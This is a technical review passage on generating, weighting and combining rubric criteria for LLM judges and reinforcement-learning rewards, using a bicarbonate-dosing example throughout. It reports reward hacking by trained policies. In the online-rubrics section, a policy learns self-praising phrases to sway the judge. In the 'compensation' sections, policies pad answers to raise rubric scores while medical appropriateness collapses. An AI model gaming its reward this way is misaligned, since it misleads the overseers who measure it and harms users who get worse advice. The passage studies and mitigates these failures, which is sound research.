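Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, turned several of these checks into one automatic procedure. They work at Meta and published it in February 2026. It runs as follows:

1. A generator reads the question and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and drafts criteria.
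2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the generator splits it into narrower ones.
3. A filter removes any criterion that favours a response from the small model Llama3-8B over one from GPT-4o, on the assumption that such a criterion points the wrong way.
4. A model removes criteria that largely repeat others.
5. Splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

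On the bicarbonate question, most of the samples would probably explain why the first correction is only partial. The generator might split that criterion into warnings about overshooting into alkalosis, falling potassium and the sodium load. The average number of criteria per rubric grew from 7.4 to about 20 in three rounds.

Shen and colleagues justify the procedure with an upper bound on how often a weighted set of criteria picks the wrong response from a pair. Each criterion has an edge μ, which measures how strongly its verdicts favour the better response, and noise with variance σ². The bound shrinks exponentially as the square of the summed edges grows relative to the variance of the summed noise. For *m* criteria with equal weights, equal edges and a correlation ρ between the noise in any two of them, this ratio simplifies to

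S = mμ² / (σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ))

With uncorrelated noise, going from 7 criteria to 20 raises S from 7μ²/σ² to 20μ²/σ². With a correlation of 0.5, S rises only from 1.75μ²/σ² to about 1.90μ²/σ², and it can't exceed 2μ²/σ² however many criteria are added. Splitting criteria therefore helps only if the new ones check different things. A criterion that favors worse answers has a negative edge and lowers the sum, so step 3 removes it.

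Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on two collections of response pairs. JudgeBench supplied 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE, has about 10,200 pairs from a public chat site, along with people's choices between them. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy as the judge.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
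| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the question and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Rubrics written from the question alone made the judge much worse than no rubric. On JudgeBench, most of the recovery came from showing the generator sample responses, and splitting and filtering added only 3.2 points before the change in weights. Sampling error on JudgeBench's 350 pairs is about 2.5 points, so that gain could be partly due to chance. The evidence for splitting and filtering is better on PPE, a far larger set, where they raised accuracy from 64.7% to 71.2%, though only the full procedure beat the judge working without a rubric.

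Sample quality also mattered a great deal. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 57.4% when all the samples came from GPT-4o, and to 54.3% when they came from both GPT-4o and Llama3.1-8B. A developer who samples only from a small policy will probably get a weaker rubric.

Two of the rules can also remove or dilute good criteria. The count in step 2 doesn't distinguish a criterion that is too broad from an essential one that strong models usually meet. For example, all eight samples may recommend about 150 mEq while a 7-billion-parameter policy still gets the dose wrong half the time. The filter in step 3 would discard a criterion for brevity if the small model wrote the shorter answer, even though brevity was one reason the human sections were better in Meta's study.

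Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B on 4,000 ordinary user requests. Qwen3-4B's reward rose by about 150% to 160% during training, compared with 10% to 20% under other rubrics. Each method measures reward with its own criteria, so these percentages mainly show that the longer rubrics left the policy more room to improve. Scores on outside tests are more informative. On the hardest part of HealthBench, Qwen3-4B gained 16.0 points in following instructions, 12.5 in completeness and 5.5 in accuracy. Expanding the rubric into many narrow points would probably help completeness most and accuracy less.

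The refined criteria still don't closely match an expert's. Tkachenko and colleagues compared methods by their agreement with experts' rubrics, and Shen and colleagues' procedure was the best of the alternatives to Tkachenko's method. It scored about 0.39, roughly midway between a single GPT-5.1 draft and the finished rubrics from Tkachenko's method.

### Changing the question along with the rubric

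Some questions are too open for any good rubric. Zhang, Feng and colleagues, at Amazon and Georgia Tech, give the example "explain machine learning", which has so many acceptable answers that a generator can only write vague criteria. Narrowing the question carelessly is worse, because the rewriting model tends to add a nonexistent guideline or glossary. The rubric then tests little more than whether the response refuses to answer, so every response fails.

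*QUBRIC* therefore begins by identifying what an answer should contain. Four strong models answer the original question, and another step extracts key points from their answers. A model picks one or two of these points and writes a realistic scenario in which the reader must reason towards them. A check then confirms that the points still answer the new question, that the scenario doesn't reveal them, that its constraints are consistent and that it is suitably difficult. The generator writes the rubric by comparing a strong model's response with the policy's and turning what the policy left out into criteria, before the pass-rate filter is applied.

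Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 such questions. The table compares it with the same model before this training and with one trained on rubrics for the original questions. ArenaHard consists of difficult user requests, PLawBench tests Chinese legal reasoning, and IFEval checks whether responses follow formatting instructions exactly.

| Training | ArenaHard | PLawBench | IFEval |
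|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | 71.0 | 54.0 | 84.0 |
| Rubrics, original questions | 68.6 | 56.4 | 80.4 |
| Rubrics, rewritten questions | 76.5 | 62.8 | 82.3 |

On ArenaHard, training on rubrics for the original questions was worse than no rubric training. The legal result is more striking because the training data contained only general instructions, but it comes from a single run. Rewriting would help less with the bicarbonate question, which already has a patient, numbers and a time limit, and is better suited to a question such as "How should doctors treat metabolic acidosis?" An expert's answer to that question could replace the four models as the source of key points, but the expert would need to confirm that the answer still fits the new scenario.

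### Looking up the facts before writing

Splitting and rewriting don't reliably catch factually wrong criteria, since the models doing the work may make the same mistake. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* describes a method called DR-Rubric, in which the generator searches for evidence before it writes criteria. Over several rounds, each building on earlier findings, it looks for facts, structural requirements and common errors that should constrain an answer. It then condenses the evidence into criteria that each check one thing and can be traced to a source. All criteria have equal weight, and the reward is the share of them that the response meets.

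An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 questions with GPT-5's rubrics scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearchBench, two tests of long research answers, beating the best competing model of similar size by 3.8 and 3.2 points. In another version, the policy wrote its own rubrics for three rounds of training. After the first round it did well on science and general knowledge but worse on research tasks, and by the third it had recovered most of the balance between them. This version doesn't need a stronger model to generate rubrics, but its rewards favor answers that agree with the policy's own interpretation of its search results.

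*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for the value of searching. It compares the same model trained on three kinds of fixed rubric. Before training, the model averaged 54.7 on four tests of long answers. After 500 steps, it averaged 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics written from a model's memory and 56.7 with rubrics based on a search. On HealthBench, one of the four tests, the model scored 37.5 before training, 34.8 after training with the rubrics written from memory and 37.9 with the search-based ones. The differences are small, but they are in the direction one would expect for medical facts.

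### Revising the rubric during training

A rubric that passes every test at the start of training can fail later because the policy changes. Criteria that distinguished between its early responses no longer do so once it meets them all. The policy also develops new faults. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, cite a policy that learned to praise itself with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often convinced the judge. In their own example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. A response that meets this criterion but adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same full score as one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

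Rezaei and colleagues, like Gunjal and colleagues, work at Scale AI. Their method writes new criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight responses to a question, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in eight pairs and lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover. It turns the useful ones into weighted criteria.
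3. A model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The instructions require o3-mini to base each new criterion on something in a response, not on its own knowledge. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in the direction of a training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so adding a missing criterion lowers the limit on the error. The proof assumes that the existing criteria and their weights are correct, and it does not rule out harm from adding a bad criterion.

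They trained Qwen2.5-7B on expert science and mathematics questions and, separately, on general questions. For the expert training, the table shows results on held-out expert questions and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For the general training, it shows results on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares responses with those of another model. The last column corrects for the judge's preference for long responses.

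| Criteria | Expert questions | GPQA-Diamond | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.6 | 34.7 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Fixed, by o3-mini | 37.1 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Fixed, by people | 39.2 | 36.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| By people, plus new ones from single responses | 40.9 | 33.6 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| By people, plus new ones from pairs | 41.5 | 38.1 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

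The last row uses the previous step's policy as the control. Its most prominent gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval over fixed human criteria, shrinks to 2.4 after correcting for length. The 2.3-point gain on the expert questions is more convincing because those are scored only on human-written criteria. Most of that gain came from adding new criteria, and comparing pairs of responses instead of reading single ones added 0.6 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the advantage over fixed human criteria is about four of the 198 questions.

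Shao and colleagues revise rubrics for a model that searches the web before it answers. Their generator receives all the policy's responses to a question and the search results behind them. It writes positive criteria for useful information that some response found and negative ones for common faults, such as copying whole passages to make citations look accurate. After scoring, the training code drops every new criterion that gave all responses the same score. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only the top few. The criteria written before training remain in use throughout.

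This selection rule can favor vague criteria. For a yes-or-no criterion that a share *p* of the responses meet, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when *p* is one half. If a criterion is so vague that the judge's verdicts are random, about half the responses would pass and the criterion would rank at the top.

Evolving criteria raised average scores by up to 2 points over the initial search-based rubrics alone, and the difference grew during training. The complete training raised the model's average on the four tests from 53.9 to 65.6, so the revisions account for a modest part of the improvement. The finished model, DR Tulu-8B, scored 75.7 on ResearchQA and 45.4 on DeepResearchBench. These scores are higher than DR-Rubric's, although DR-Rubric's developers reported that their model beat DR Tulu. The results probably conflict because the developers tested all the models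 with the same simulated search tool, so it is still unclear which method produces better criteria.

### The weakening link to the expert

Criteria drawn from the policy's responses are not directly tied to the expert's answer. In the method of Rezaei and colleagues, o3-mini receives the question, two responses and the current rubric, and its output alone determines which differences earn credit. Suppose it adds eight criteria with a weight of 3 each to the bicarbonate rubric. The total positive weight rises from 22 to 46, and less than half of it now comes from the expert's answer. A response that recommends all 780 mEq could make up the points it loses on the dose with a tidy monitoring plan and a clear layout, if those features distinguished the two responses in that step.

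More criteria also mean more work for the judge. Rezaei and colleagues' expert questions had an average of 18 human-written criteria, so adding eight raises the number of verdicts per response by over 40%. The judge also has to make the eight comparisons for each question.

Both methods keep the original criteria, which limits the drift only if those criteria still carry most of the weight. Developers who have a reference answer can also score it on each new criterion. If a criterion penalises something in the reference answer, or rewards advice that the expert warned against, someone should review it before it is added to the reward. If it rewards something the expert merely left out, such as the repeat blood test in the bicarbonate case, it may still be a good criterion.

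## Weighting the criteria and combining them into one score

Grading a response against a rubric produces a list of verdicts, but GRPO requires a single number for each response. That number depends on the weights and on the rule that combines the verdicts. A poor rule can rank a dangerous answer above a safe one even when every criterion is sound.

### Two ways to combine the verdicts

Weighted-sum scoring adds the weights of the criteria that a response meets and divides by the total weight, which puts short and long rubrics on the same scale. The division makes no difference in ordinary GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group.

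A weighted sum can also use graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a drawback of each. Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties. With graded scores, the judge may separate good from bad responses by six points on one criterion and by two on another, so the first criterion counts three times as much even though the weights are equal.

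In whole-rubric scoring, the judge does the combining:

r = f(x, y, {d₁, d₂, …, dₖ})

Here x is the question, y the response, dⱼ the text of a criterion with its category label, and f the judge's overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues prompted the judge to consider all the criteria together and to give a lower rating to a response that violates several of them. This takes one judgment per response instead of seven or more, and nobody has to set weights, but a rating of 6 can't be traced back to the criteria that caused it.

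For their weighted sums, Gunjal and colleagues kept the generator's categories but replaced its numbers with weights set by hand: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, which a response earns by avoiding the fault. This raised the weight of the bicarbonate pitfall from a fifth of the weight for the correct dose to nine-tenths.

### The bicarbonate answers, scored

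Suppose response A restates the patient's values, applies the formula, shows the multiplication and notes that the deficit is severe and calls for careful treatment. It then recommends giving all 780 mEq. Response B recommends about 150 mEq, explains why the first correction is only partial and warns about overcorrection, but it contains no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
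|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Safe dose | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reason for partial correction | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Calculation steps | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Patient's values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Severity of the deficit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Pitfall avoided (mentions the risks) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

Response A scores 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, and response B scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. The answer that could harm the patient comes out slightly ahead.

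Whether Response A ranks above Response B depends on one debatable verdict. The criterion on calculation steps requires a response to show how to reach 780 mEq "before noting the adjusted dose for safety". Response A does the first part but never adjusts the dose. A judge who insists on both parts would give A only 2.0/5.3, or 0.38, and B would lead. Judges often credit half-met criteria, so the lenient score is realistic.

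Other conventions change the scores just as easily. With the generator's original weights, A leads by 0.55 to 0.41 under a lenient judge, and the two tie at 0.41 under a strict one. If the training code applied the pitfall's printed wording, "Does not mention the risks", with a weight of +0.9, A would earn points for omitting the risks and win by 0.68 to 0.32. Under whole-rubric scoring, a sensible judge would mark A down heavily for the dose, but a judge that simply counted violations would still prefer A, because A violates three criteria and B violates four.

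Suppose the training group also contains a perfect response and an empty one. The empty response scores zero because it, too, fails to mention the risks.

| Response | Reward, lenient judge | Advantage | Reward, strict judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | +1.41 | 1.00 | +1.49 |
| A, full dose | 0.51 | +0.03 | 0.38 | −0.25 |
| B, safe dose | 0.49 | −0.03 | 0.49 | +0.07 |
| Empty | 0.00 | −1.41 | 0.00 | −1.31 |

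In this group the wrong order does little harm because the perfect response dominates the update, but a small model may rarely write a perfect response. If the group has two responses like A and two like B, the lenient judge's rewards give each A response an advantage of +1 and each B response an advantage of −1. GRPO then pushes the policy towards the 780 mEq dose as strongly as it would if the rewards differed by much more than 0.02. The strict judge's rewards push it just as strongly in the opposite direction.

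### How much the weights matter

Training experiments show surprisingly little benefit from careful weighting, although better weights can correct a ranking like this one. For example, tripling the weight of the safe dose would put B ahead by 0.63 to 0.37 even with the lenient judge.

Gunjal and colleagues tested this on HealthBench with criteria written from physicians' answers. Their policy scored 37.2% after training with the full rubrics, 38.8% without the category labels that marked some criteria as more important than others, and 34.9% with only the Essential criteria.

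This comparison is only weak evidence that the labels did harm. Removing them raised the score by 1.6 points, but this full-rubric score differs by 1.3 points from the 35.9% for what looks like the same set-up. Essential criteria alone scored only 1.0 point below the lower of the two full-rubric scores, which is also weak evidence that they do worse. They plausibly do, since a list of two or three yes-or-no items often gives every response in a group the same reward.

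*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison between equal weights and weights that GPT-4o predicted for each criterion. Averaged over six benchmarks, equal weights scored slightly higher on Qwen2.5-7B (43.5 against 43.3), while the predicted weights scored higher on Qwen3-8B (58.6 against 58.0) and Qwen3-30B (66.4 against 65.5). Shen and colleagues' adjusted weights beat equal weights, but only in a test of how well a judge chose between finished responses.

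The differences are probably small partly because better responses usually meet more criteria of every kind, so any reasonable set of weights ranks responses similarly. Weights matter most when one response is thorough but wrong and the other is brief but right, as with A and B, and averages over thousands of questions can hide those cases.

### Buying back a missed decision

When criteria are combined in a weighted sum, a policy that misses the decision that matters can recover the points by meeting easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this weakness compensation. A response that gets a dose wrong has many more ways to make up the lost points with 30 criteria than with seven.

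The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from Li, Zhao and colleagues' RubricHub dataset, with about 30 criteria per question. They scored the trained model on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on the criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria, also written by physicians, for whether the response gets the decision right for the particular user. For example, one criterion is that an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text. The researchers did not use the appropriateness criteria in training.

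Under the weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

In a weighted sum, each criterion earns a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. Getting the triage right requires clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while adding a reminder to drink fluids takes almost no skill. If both carry the same weight, the policy can raise its reward more easily by adding the reminder. The researchers checked this before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only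 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Training with the weighted sum made the answers less appropriate according to all three judges, but the size of the drop varied. The main results use DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as an average physician did. The drop was only 8.2 points with a judge from the same model family as the training judge, and 19.3 points with GPT-5.6-luna, which is from a third family.

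### Criteria that must hold together

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, stops the judge from scoring each criterion alone. Before training, a model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a clinical protocol. In triage, these are ruling out emergencies, investigating, and deciding where the patient should go. It then rewrites each group as a short paragraph. The judge returns one verdict per group, and the group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold:

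r = (W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + … + W_K s_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

W is the summed weight of a group's criteria, and s is 1 if the response meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Each paragraph also ends with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group regardless of what else the response contains.

Grouping changes what the policy gains from improving on one criterion. Let pᵢ be the probability that it meets criterion *i*. Under the weighted sum, the expected reward rises with pᵢ at a constant rate, the criterion's share of the total weight. If the criteria in a group hold independently, the rate under grouping is

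∂E[r]/∂pᵢ = (group's share of the total weight) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group)

Suppose the safe dose, the reason for partial correction and the warning about risks form one group on the bicarbonate question. The group has 2.6/5.3, or 49%, of the weight. Under the weighted sum, the safe dose pays at a rate of 0.19 regardless of the rest. Under grouping, it pays 0.35 if the policy already meets the other two criteria with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, but only 0.03 if those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. Isolated fragments earn almost nothing and completing a group earns a lot. The same formula implies that a weak policy gets little encouragement when it first starts to get the dose right. (The independence assumption is poor here, since a response that explains the partial correction will usually mention the risks too.)

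Grouping still doesn't put B ahead of A. If the other four criteria form a calculation group, A completes that group and scores 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, while B completes the dosing group and scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. These scores are the same as before because rewards still add up across groups. Grouping also makes the disputed verdict matter more, since A loses the whole calculation group and scores zero if the judge strictly applies the criterion on calculation steps. Putting all seven criteria into one group would give both responses zero. A failure clause in the calculation group that rules out giving the full calculated amount at once would reliably separate them, provided the generator includes it.

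The table shows the medical results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
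| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One group for the whole rubric | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| Whole-rubric scoring | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Tripling the weight of the critical criteria fixed the bicarbonate example but didn't help here. The run also removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria. Only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical, so if the weights started out equal, the two changes together raised their share of the total to about 38%, and most of the reward was still available from other criteria. Shorter answers barely helped either, so length alone doesn't explain the fall.

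Grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness, which is strong evidence that the combining rule caused part of the loss. But whole-rubric scoring, which needs no grouping, rewriting or failure clauses, did as well as ProRubric on both measures. With the larger Qwen3-8B, it scored slightly higher on appropriateness (47.6 versus 45.8). The evidence supports not rewarding each criterion separately, but it doesn't show that strict groups are the best alternative. With a single group, all the responses in about two-thirds of the sets received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those sets.

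None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, because adding material to complete another group still raises the reward. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80% of the pairs it could decide.

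Two additions helped further. With a moderate penalty for drifting from the starting model, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. Adding one general criterion to every rubric, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the asker, raised appropriateness to 34.2 under the weighted sum, 43.1 with ProRubric and 44.1 under whole-rubric scoring. Part of that gain came from the criterion being nearly the same as what the test measures.

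Supervised fine-tuning on RubricHub's model-written answers, each the best of six by rubric score, scored highest on appropriateness, at 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, the 8-billion-parameter model trained this way lost 12 points on a test of hard science questions, while reinforcement learning with either reward gained about seven. For a purely medical model, using the rubrics to select training answers may have worked better than using them as rewards.

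Compensation was also less severe outside medicine. On a different appropriateness scale that applies to any subject, the weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and raised it by 16.0 in writing. The science questions came from Gunjal and colleagues, whose rubrics are much shorter than RubricHub's. Shorter rubrics may leave less room for compensation, but subject and rubric length changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

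### Credit that depends on another criterion

Within a group, all criteria are treated alike, but some criteria make sense only if another is met. Credit for using evidence well should depend on the evidence being accurate, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice. GEAR, the method in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), represents these relations as a graph, with arrows from each condition to the criteria that depend on it.

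A model draws the graph once for each rubric, before training. If a response fails a condition, the criteria that depend on it keep only part of their credit: 60% for a weak prerequisite, 20% for a strong one and none where the criterion doesn't apply at all. The judge may also be unsure whether the condition holds. GEAR therefore adjusts the score pᵢ of each criterion in proportion:

qᵢ = pᵢ × product over its conditions *j* of (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ)

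Here qⱼ is the condition's adjusted score, and λ is the share of credit kept if the condition fails. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with qᵢ in place of the raw verdicts.

On the bicarbonate question, the graph could make the safe dose a strong prerequisite for the calculation steps, since those steps are meant to produce an adjusted dose. Response A would then keep 0.14 of the 0.7 points for the steps and score 0.40, behind B's 0.49, even with a lenient judge. But a model could just as reasonably make the formula a prerequisite for the dose, since the expert calculates first and adjusts afterwards. Then B would lose most of its credit for the dose and score 0.34, while A would stay at 0.51. The graph makes the dependence explicit, but someone still has to know which step matters for the patient's safety to draw it correctly.

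Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with the weighted sum and three times with GEAR. On 500 HealthBench questions, the model scored 56.7 with the weighted sum and 62.9 with GEAR. On PLawBench, the Chinese legal benchmark, it scored 68.4 with the weighted sum and 75.2 with GEAR. Adding GEAR to the weighted-sum method of Gunjal and colleagues raised scores from 49.5 to 55.0 on the medical questions and from 62.3 to 68.8 on the legal ones. A graph with randomly rearranged arrows did slightly worse than no graph, so the specific relations mattered.

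A simpler alternative is to write each condition into the text of the dependent criterion and keep the weighted sum. This raised the average over medicine, law and writing from 66.4 to 69.9, more than half of the gain from GEAR, which scored 72.6. A developer could do the same for the bicarbonate rubric by giving credit for the calculation only "if the response then recommends a reduced dose".

Removing all credit whenever a condition failed did worse than the plain sum, scoring 54.6 on HealthBench and 65.0 on PLawBench. Huang and colleagues found that two other strict rules also did worse, averaging about three to four points below equal weights on all three of their models. One rule lets a failed requirement veto the reward, and the other bases the reward on the lowest-scoring criterion. These results appear to conflict with ProRubric's, where strict groups raised both coverage and appropriateness.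 The difference may come from how the judge reaches its verdicts. ProRubric's judge assesses a group as a whole, whereas a gate acts on separate verdicts, so one wrong verdict can remove credit for several criteria that the response met. In cases labelled by people, the strict gate kept 23% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, and GEAR kept 65%.

These benchmarks use detailed rubrics, so they mainly test coverage. In 250 blind comparisons, human readers preferred GEAR's answer 73% of the time when they had a preference, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric rather than whether the medicine was correct. Two annotators found 92% of a sample of arrows valid, but they didn't look for missing arrows. In the bicarbonate graph, a missing arrow from the dose would leave A with the top score.

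### Weights that follow the policy

Fixed weights also take no account of what the policy has already learned. Once nearly every response is fluent and well organised, most of the remaining improvement lies in the harder criteria. Focal Reward, the method of Huang and colleagues, moves weight towards those criteria during training:

1. The judge compares the eight responses to a question in pairs and scores them on each criterion from 0 to 10.
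2. The training code combines the scores with the starting weights and ranks the responses.
3. For each criterion it calculates a saturation P, the average score as a share of the maximum, with higher-ranked responses counting more.
4. It multiplies each starting weight by (1 − P)², rescales the weights to their original total, and ranks the responses again.

Suppose the best responses to the bicarbonate question reach 90% of the maximum on the calculation criteria and 50% on the dosing criteria. The multipliers are then 0.01 and 0.25, so the dosing criteria carry 96% of the total weight and B easily beats A. This is the largest correction any of these methods makes to the example.

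Focal Reward would make an equally large error if the policy were better at dosing than at calculation. With the percentages swapped, the calculation criteria would carry 96% of the weight, and A would score much higher than B. Focal Reward gives more weight to the criteria the policy tends to fail, whether or not they matter to the patient. An incorrect criterion, such as one that gives the deficit as 78 mEq, would also keep a high weight, because good responses would keep failing it.

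On average, the method gave modest but consistent gains, beating the best fixed weights by 1.4 to 2.5 points across six benchmarks on three models and by about 1.4 to 1.5 points on HealthBench. Most of the benefit comes from continuing to update the weights. On the general benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.6 with Focal Reward but 46.0 when the researchers calculated the new weights once and froze them, about the same as with equal weights. Answers were also shorter than under fixed weights. This may be a sign of less compensation, although the researchers didn't measure appropriateness on separate criteria.

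### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues drop the weighted sum altogether. They treat a rubric as an exam and each criterion as a question, and ask what level of quality would best explain the verdicts. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised tests, gives each question two parameters. Difficulty, b, is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. Discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. For a response of quality z,

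P(meets criterion *j*) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the question and criterion, and the verdicts collected in training keep it up to date. The reward is the most probable value of z given all the verdicts and a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.

With the logistic curve, which is more common in machine learning, the ranking would depend only on the sum of the discriminations of the criteria met, which is another weighted sum. With the normal curve, the effect of a verdict also depends on how surprising it is. Meeting a criterion instead of missing it shifts the evidence by a·φ(u)/[P(1 − P)], where u is a(z − b), P is the probability of meeting the criterion and φ is the normal density. With a = 1, the shift is 1.60 when the odds are even and 2.43 when the criterion lies two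 units above or below the response's quality. A weak response therefore gains a lot by meeting a hard criterion, and a strong one loses a lot by missing an easy one.

The method doesn't use the rubric's weights, which affects the scores in the bicarbonate example. Suppose the four calculation criteria are easy, with b = −1, the three dosing criteria are hard, with b = 1, and the discriminations and the spread of the prior are all 1. With a lenient judge, the most probable quality is 0.08 for A and −0.23 for B, because B's credit for the harder criteria doesn't make up for missing four easy ones. The underlying problem is that the method assumes one quality drives every verdict. A model can be good at arithmetic and bad at judging risk, and no single value of z describes that combination. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that several quality scores might suit rubrics with such trade-offs.

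Their 1.7-point gain over the weighted sum was on Qwen3.5-4B, with one training run per method. The new reward did 0.2 points worse than the weighted sum on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points better on Llama-3.1-8B. On HealthBench and ResearchQA, which use criteria from outside the training data, the gains were between 0.1 and 0.7 points. Tyagi and colleagues' reweighting, which keeps a weighted sum, achieved about half of the 1.7-point gain in the same comparison. So far, there is little evidence that the method trains better policies.

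It looks more useful as a way to reduce judging time, the slowest part of each training step in these experiments. The same statistics predict how much each criterion would reveal about the current responses, so the judge can start with the most informative one, update the estimates, and continue until it reaches a limit. A policy trained with half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the full weighted sum, and each step took 24% to 29% less time.

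The savings carry a risk for safety criteria. A criterion is most informative when the responses have an even chance of meeting it. Two units from that point, with a = 1, it is expected to give only about a fifth as much information. The judge would therefore tend to skip checking for a warning that nearly every response includes, and would miss the rare response that leaves it out.

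## Choosing the judge and measuring its errors

The reward depends on the judge's verdicts being correct, however they are combined. On the bicarbonate question, one disputed verdict was enough to rank the dangerous response first. To test a judge, developers collect responses, ask experts to mark each criterion as met or not met, and compare the judge's verdicts with the experts'.

### Measuring agreement

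A judge gives a false credit when it marks an unmet criterion as met, and a false rejection when it marks a met criterion as unmet. The simplest measure of a judge is the share of its verdicts that match the experts'. This measure treats both errors the same and can make a poor judge look accurate.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software for grading with rubrics. In one example, Gemini-3-Flash judged whether 100 chatbot answers were factually accurate. A language model had written both the answers and the correct labels.

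| | Judged accurate | Judged inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled accurate | 70 | 2 |
| Labelled inaccurate | 11 | 17 |

The judge matched the labels 87% of the time, but it credited 11 of the 28 inaccurate answers (39%) while rejecting only 3% of the accurate ones.

Two other measures are harder to flatter. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, given how often the judge and the labels use each verdict:

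κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the example, pₑ is 0.72 × 0.81 + 0.28 × 0.19, or 0.64, and κ also comes to 0.64. Macro-F1 calculates a score for each of the two verdicts and averages them. The score for "met" is

F1 = 2 × correct credits / (2 × correct credits + false credits + false rejections)

The score for "not met" is calculated the same way, but with correct rejections in place of correct credits. Here the two scores are 0.92 and 0.72, so macro-F1, their average, is 0.82. Macro-F1 gives both verdicts equal weight even when one is rare, which is why *ClinConsensus* prefers it to raw agreement.

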